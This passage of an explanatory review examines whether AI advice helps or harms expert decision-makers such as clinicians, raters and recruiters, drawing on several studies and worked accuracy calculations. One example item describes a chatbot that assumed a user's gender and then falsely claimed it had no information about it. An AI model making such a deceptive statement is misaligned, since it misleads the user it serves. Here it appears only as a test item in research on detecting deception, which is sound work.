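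The raters and Sonnet had nearly the same accuracy but made many of their mistakes on different items. The raters alone were right on 12.7% of items and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so someone who always chose correctly between them would reach 78%. Assisted raters scored much lower, at 61.7% when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet and 64.5% when they worked through subtasks prepared by Gemini 3 Flash.

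These small changes are the net result of larger ones in opposite directions. With Sonnet's candidate answers, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. With Gemini's subtasks, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the rest.

The researchers had tried to prevent this by putting the candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence, so that raters would consider each answer on its merits. But when the model's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging deception and 16% of the time when predicting which of two replies a user had preferred.

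In one item, for example, a chatbot told a user that an eating disorder was statistically less likely in "my demographic", which presumed the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called the second message deceptive. Sonnet's list included that answer, but also a confident explanation of why the message was truthful, and two of the three assisted raters chose the wrong answer.

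Giving raters subtasks didn't guarantee that they thought independently either. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the steps, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

The robot tasks come closest to the case of our clinician, who is 7 points more accurate than the model. On 511 test tasks, unaided raters were right 84.7% of the time and Sonnet 78.3%. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right 82.6% of the time. On tasks with detailed unsafe plans, which a robot should refuse, they were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% for unaided raters.

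Accuracy fell most on factual questions that required web research. Sonnet wrote its suggestions without searching the web, and raters who saw the suggestions were 26 points less accurate than raters who didn't. Advice from a model that lacks the information it needs can evidently do much more harm than the model's usual accuracy would suggest.

The researchers tested the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so some of these differences may reflect who took part. But the pattern is hard to dismiss entirely, because it appeared with two methods, each using a different model.

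Routing did no better here than in Xu and colleagues' study. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of assistance. Even with the best routing rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the people and the model was more accurate alone. When the model's confidence was low, people did better than it on only some subjects. On questions that Sonnet answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly, people who disagreed with it were right more often than it was on cultural knowledge (33 to 17), but less often on reasoning problems (11 to 17).

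The three studies aren't independent, because Rishub Jain helped lead all of them. He and others have since left Google DeepMind to continue the work at Sampura Research, a nonprofit they founded. None of the studies used domain experts as raters, and judging from these studies, nobody outside this group has repeated the comparison of evidence with answers.

### What the form of advice changes

The model was equally accurate for all ten groups in the fact-checking experiment, but the groups differed in how often raters adopted its right and wrong conclusions. These rates are *a* and *b* in the formula for the gain from advice.

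Jain and colleagues didn't record a first answer from each assisted rater, but we can estimate the net effect of the assistance by comparing the assisted groups with the unaided one. Unaided raters misjudged 28.7% of the sentences the model got right. On those sentences, raters shown evidence, reasoning and a label made about 51% fewer mistakes, and raters shown search results with evidence made about 28% fewer. On the sentences the model got wrong, the first group gave about 27% fewer correct answers than unaided raters, while the second group gave no fewer.

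We can apply those rates to our 80% accurate clinician and the two 73% accurate models from earlier. The distinct model can correct 8 of the clinician's mistakes, and the similar model can correct only 2.

| Form of advice | Right advice taken up | Wrong advice taken up | Clinician with distinct model | Clinician with similar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, reasoning and label | 51% | 27% | 80.1% | 78.6% |
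| Search results and evidence | 28% | 0% | 82.2% | 80.6% |

When the model shows only evidence, the clinician takes up about half as much of the good advice as with the fuller output, but ends up more accurate with either model. The fuller output barely helps the clinician with the distinct model and makes the clinician less accurate with the similar one.

These rates come from laypeople checking facts, and it isn't clear what on a scan would serve the same purpose as a quotation. A rater can read a quotation and see whether it supports a claim. A heat map shows where the model found something but gives the clinician nothing to check the finding against, and heat maps alone did not make the radiographers in the previous section more accurate. Marks on an image can also mislead even without a diagnosis. For example, readers of mammograms missed more of the cancers that the system had left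 unmarked.

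## Which experts gain, and would a more accurate model help them more?

People who are less accurate than a model usually gain the most from its advice. People who are more accurate than the model seem to gain little, although few experiments have looked at them separately. A more accurate model would usually help more, but that depends on which mistakes it stops making and on whether the expert keeps working as carefully.

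### One model, many gaps

Our clinician's 80% could be the average of a department in which some people read 70% of scans correctly and others 90%. A model with 73% accuracy is 3 points better than the weakest and 17 points worse than the strongest. Suppose that everyone follows right advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time, and that nobody's mistakes are related to the model's. With advice, the 70% clinician would rise to 80.8% and the 80% clinician to 84.5%, but the 90% clinician would fall to 88.2%. Anyone above about 87% would have to be better than their colleagues at telling right advice from wrong to avoid losing accuracy.

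In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured how gains from AI advice vary with ability. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging from video clips whether blood in the vessels of mouse brains is flowing or stalled. The players judged 40 clips alone and later another 40 with advice from a simulated model that was 75% accurate.

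| Players | Number | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 74% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% |

The high performers agreed with 91% of the right advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice. Someone who ignored the advice and was right 88% of the time would have produced similar figures, so these figures don't show that the high performers used the model skilfully.

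With only nine high performers, the experiment could have missed a true gain or loss of about 5 points. It may also have overstated how accurate they were without advice, because Inkpen and colleagues used the same 40 unaided clips to select them and to measure that accuracy. Some of the nine were probably lucky on those clips. The same people had scored 83% on 20 practice clips just before, so the advice may have helped them a little.

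*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that avoids this problem because it had a control group that never saw advice. The researchers asked 732 people recruited online to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Everyone pictured was either 16 to 19 or 23 to 26. About two thirds of the participants saw a model's estimate on half of the photographs. They were told that the model was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. It ranked in the top 6% of people working alone.

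The advice raised accuracy by 6.9 points on average, from 65.5%. Less accurate people gained more, and so did better calibrated people, meaning those whose average confidence was close to their actual accuracy. The researchers' regression gives the following gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure:

| Accuracy without advice | Gain if well calibrated | Gain if poorly calibrated |
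|---|---|---|
| Low | About 10 points | About 7 points |
| High | About 5 points | About 3 points |

So able people gained too, but Caplin and colleagues don't give a separate estimate for the few who were better than the model. If the trend continued in a straight line, someone exactly as accurate as the model would gain 3 or 4 points. That estimate is probably too high, because measuring ability on a limited number of photographs makes the trend look flatter than it is.

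About four in five participants were overconfident. More confident people did relatively badly on photographs where the model was right, presumably because they ignored good advice, while less confident people did relatively badly where it was wrong. When an expert and a weaker model disagree, the model is usually wrong, so underconfidence could hurt an expert more than overconfidence. According to research the paper cites, short training courses can improve calibration, but the experiment didn't test whether they would help people use advice.

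Neither experiment used professionals, but Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) did in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They asked clinicians specialising in dermatology to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each clinician judged about 15 images alone, then judged the same images with a model's diagnosis at least two weeks later. Of the 109 who completed both rounds, 77 improved, 31 declined and one stayed the same. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 66.2% to 72.3%. The model's was 81%, so it was more accurate than most of these clinicians.

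The 31 clinicians who scored lower with advice were not necessarily harmed by it. Each clinician saw only 15 images, so a single answer was worth about 7 points. If every clinician had the same underlying gain of 6 points and changed four or five answers, about a quarter would still score lower by chance, close to the 28% who did. Researchers would need to test each clinician on many more images to find out who really loses from advice.

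Chanda and colleagues also report results by experience, but these mostly compare two forms of advice, a diagnosis alone and a diagnosis with explanations. They don't show whether experienced clinicians gained more or less than others from having advice at all. The explanations came in a later round, when the model named and marked the suspicious features behind its diagnosis. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 73.2%. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) tended to gain slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used it had done best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the explanations were added.

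The larger gains for less accurate people also fit Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis, described earlier.

### Which of the model's mistakes are worth fixing?

Closing the 7-point gap would help the 80% clinician most if the model improved on the scans that the clinician misreads. If the model learns to read one of these scans, the clinician corrects the error 75% of the time. If it learns to read a scan that the clinician already reads correctly, it prevents an error that the clinician would have made 30% of the time. The first kind of improvement therefore helps the clinician 2.5 times as much.

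The distinct model from earlier is right on 8 scans that the clinician misreads and wrong on 15 that the clinician reads correctly, and its advice raises the clinician's accuracy to 81.5%. If the model learned to read 2 more of the scans the clinician misreads, the clinician would reach 83%. It would have to learn 5 of the scans the clinician already reads correctly to produce the same result. The model could also become more useful while becoming less accurate. If it gained those 2 scans but lost 4 that the clinician reads correctly, its accuracy would fall to 71%, and the clinician's would rise to 81.8%.

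Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, built a trade-off of this kind into training. Their system looks at each case and either answers alone or pays a cost to ask a person. The aim is to maximise the average of

*q*(*u*₁ − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*u*₀,

where *q* is 1 if the system asks the person and 0 if it doesn't, *c* is the cost of asking, *u*₁ is the value of the final answer with the person's help, and *u*₀ is its value without that help. Ordinary training tries to maximise *u*₀ on every case, then works out when to ask. In joint training, the model and the policy for asking learn together. During training, *q* can be a fraction, and the closer it is to 1 on some case, the less the model's own mistake there counts. This pushes the model to do well on the cases it will have to answer alone, even if it gets worse at the rest.

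They tested this on two tasks. In one, the system sorted images of galaxies into five classes and could ask a single volunteer for help. The consensus of more than 30 volunteers counted as the right answer. In the other, it looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 slides that pathologists had also read under time pressure. The researchers added up the penalties for mistakes and for asking people, then compared joint training with ordinary training. In one family of methods, joint training cut this total by an average of 39% for the simplest galaxy model and about 9% for larger ones. On the slides, the average reduction was about 5% for the simplest model and at most 2% for larger ones, and some of the differences could have been due to chance.

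More than two thirds of the pathologists' mistakes fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. Joint training reduced the model's error rate on that group from 29% to zero but increased it on another group, which the pathologists read almost perfectly. The total cost fell by only 2%, and the difficult group contained only about a dozen slides, so the result illustrates the trade-off better than it shows how much a hospital would gain.

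Joint training helped more when the model was too simple to learn the whole task, and when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. In both situations, training had to prioritize avoiding some mistakes over others. The same is true when a developer's model can't match the experts.

Wilder and colleagues used answers that people had already given, so no expert saw the model's advice. An expert might trust a model less after seeing it fail on easy cases, or might find those failures easier to catch. Hemmer and colleagues' study of distorted images, described at the beginning, suggests that laypeople can benefit from a model with this kind of training. Prompting a model to make different mistakes would be easier than training it to, but prompting had little effect in the 2026 forecasting study mentioned earlier.

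### Choosing between misses and false alarms

Moving a model's cut-off also changes which mistakes it makes, without any retraining. Inkpen and colleagues tested this by giving players one of three versions of their 75% accurate model. A sensitive version recognised 95% of stalled vessels and 55% of flowing ones, a cautious version recognised 55% of stalled vessels and 95% of flowing ones, and a balanced version recognised 75% of each. The players themselves recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so the sensitive version was most accurate on the type of vessel they more often got wrong.

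Among the middle performers, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the sensitive version, from 68% to 72% with the cautious one and from 66% to 70% with the balanced one. Only the gain with the sensitive version was statistically significant, and it came from just eight people. Players overall agreed with fewer of the sensitive version's mistakes (32%) than the cautious version's (52%), probably because they could see for themselves that blood was flowing. The version made no detectable difference to the high performers, but there were only about three of them per version.

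The versions were equally accurate only because half of the clips showed stalls. In the ordinary game, flowing vessels are four times as common as stalled ones. With that mix, the sensitive version would be 63% accurate and the cautious one 87%.

The better choice of adviser could also depend on the mix of vessels. In the experiment, the sensitive version raised accuracy by about 8.5 points on average across all its players, and the cautious version by about 6.5. If players' ability to recognise each kind of vessel improved by the same amounts on the ordinary mix, the gains would be about 6 points with the sensitive version and 8 with the cautious one. But the sensitive version would still help players find more stalls. A hospital choosing a cut-off therefore needs to know how common the disease is among its patients, how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and where its own clinicians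 are weak.

### Does a better model make people careless?

The calculations so far assume that experts work just as hard whichever model they have. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that they may not. In his mathematical model, a person can make an effort and find the right answer for certain, or skip the effort and follow the machine's signal. The person is always right if the machine is useless, because they always make the effort, and also if it is perfect, when they need no effort. Between these extremes, the person sometimes trusts a wrong signal, so accuracy falls at first and then rises as the machine improves. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that in practice effort doesn't guarantee a right answer, which would make the initial fall smaller.

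He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were right. He randomly assigned recruiters to have no AI, an AI that was 75% accurate, one that was 85% accurate, or one that was always right, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before judging the 32 that counted.

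Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, and did slightly better. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference.

Popular accounts make the result sound much stronger. Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that also appears on Big Think, says recruiters with the better AI blindly followed its recommendations and made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, checked this against the paper. By his reading, recruiters were 72.3% accurate without AI, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate AI.

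Both AIs therefore helped, as Dell'Acqua also reports, and the difference of one percentage point between them isn't statistically significant. Dell'Acqua does find a significant difference on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but Collins points out that it only just passes the usual threshold. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the stated accuracy (one had performed "very well" and the other "well"). He suspects that the difference in accuracy wouldn't replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

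If the recruiters had blindly followed the 85% AI, they would have been 85% accurate. They were 74.4% accurate, so they must have overruled it on at least one application in ten, usually wrongly. The popular account also describes recruiters with the weaker AI as improving over time, as does the paper's abstract. But when Dell’Acqua compared the first and second halves of the applications that counted, accuracy had hardly changed in any group. The HBS AI Institute featured the study again in 2026, as a look back at the original experiment, not a new test.

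Even the 75% AI was slightly more accurate than the average unaided recruiter, so the experiment doesn't show how experts respond to a model less accurate than they are. It still gives a reason to check whether a better model makes experts less careful, though the effect would have to be large to outweigh the better advice. If our clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, replacing a 73% model with a 78% one would do harm only if the clinician's own accuracy fell from 80% to below about 74%.

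### When the expert is worried about blame

*Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) shows that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions even if the expert is perfectly rational and never careless. The result assumes that the expert wants to be right but also wants the model to be wrong, whatever the expert decides. The model's mistake makes the expert look better if the expert is right, and means the expert is blamed less if not.

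Suppose that 60% of scans are healthy, that the clinician is right on 80% of scans of either kind, and that the clinician's mistakes are independent of the model's. The clinician values a right answer at +1, a mistake that the model also made at −1, and a mistake made against the model's advice at −3. If the model is slightly less than 75% accurate, the clinician's best policy is to report disease only when both the clinician's reading and the model's indicate it, which gives an accuracy of about 81%. Once the model is more than 75% accurate, the clinician does best to copy it on every scan, because the penalty for a mistake made against its advice is so large. The clinician's accuracy then drops to 75%, and returns to 81% only when the model's accuracy reaches 81%.

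In general, the clinician starts copying the model when

model's odds of being right > clinician's odds × odds that a scan is healthy × *γ*.

Here *γ* compares what the clinician can gain and lose by going against the model. It is the difference in payoff between being right alone and being wrong together, divided by the difference in payoff between being right together and being wrong alone. In the example, *γ* is (1 + 1)/(1 + 3), or 0.5. The clinician's odds are 4 to 1 and the odds that a scan is healthy are 1.5 to 1, so the threshold is 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 3. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a model accuracy of 75%. If the clinician cared only about being right, *γ* would be 1. The clinician would then start copying only when the model was about 86% accurate, and accuracy wouldn't drop.

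A clinician with these motives does better with our 73% model than with a 76% one. The 73% model leaves the clinician's accuracy at 80.1%, while the 76% model lowers it to 76%. Fear of blame causes this drop, so a hospital could prevent it by judging clinicians on whether they were right, regardless of the model's advice. Lagziel and Tsodikovich also suggest adjusting liability and rewards.

The opposite motive can also do harm, because an expert who gets enough credit for being right when the model is wrong may ignore useful advice. To show that such motives are realistic, the paper cites a study of tennis umpires that found being overruled by AI to be a large psychological burden. How strong these motives are in a hospital would depend on its rules and local law.

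### When people learn from the model

Working with a model can also change how accurate people are without it. He, Li and colleagues studied this in two field experiments on lung cancer diagnosis at a large teaching hospital in China (*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, 2025). The participants were medical students with no experience of reading scans, so we can't tell from the results whether experts would learn the same way. Each student judged 30 chest scans, on which the model was 83% accurate.

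The experiment with 240 students compared their unaided accuracy on the last 15 scans. Students who had never seen the model's output were right 78% of the time, and those who had seen it on the first 15 scans were right 88%. Students who had seen some of the model's output in their short training workshop, but then judged every scan alone, were right 82%.

The other experiment tested 336 students with the model's advice available on every scan. Those who had also trained with the model followed 84% of its correct advice, compared with 77% for those with ordinary training. They followed about a third of its wrong advice, and the difference from the other group was within the margin of error. Experts, too, might make better use of a weaker model after training with it.

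He and colleagues also asked whether the students came to share more of the same mistakes. They simulated groups of three, in which a third person settled any disagreement between the other two. Groups of students who had never seen the model were 82% accurate, compared with 87% if their mistakes had been independent. For students who had used the model on the first 15 scans, the figures were 93% and 96%. The researchers conclude from this smaller gap that using the model this way left people's mistakes more varied. But the gap also shrinks when students make fewer mistakes of every kind. Groups without the model made about 1.4 times as many mistakes as they would have if their mistakes had been independent, compared with about 1.75 times for groups that had used it.

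These figures show how the students' mistakes overlapped with each other. For an expert advised by a model, the overlap between the expert's mistakes and the model's matters more.

Learning can also hide a model's benefit. Suppose our clinician learns from the distinct model to read 2 of the 8 scans that only the model used to get right. The clinician's unaided accuracy rises to 82%, and their lead over the model widens to 9 points. The model's advice can now correct only 6 of the clinician's errors. At the same rates of following advice, the clinician would correct 4.5 errors and add 4.5 new ones. A trial at that point would show no benefit from the advice, even though working with the model had made the clinician more accurate.
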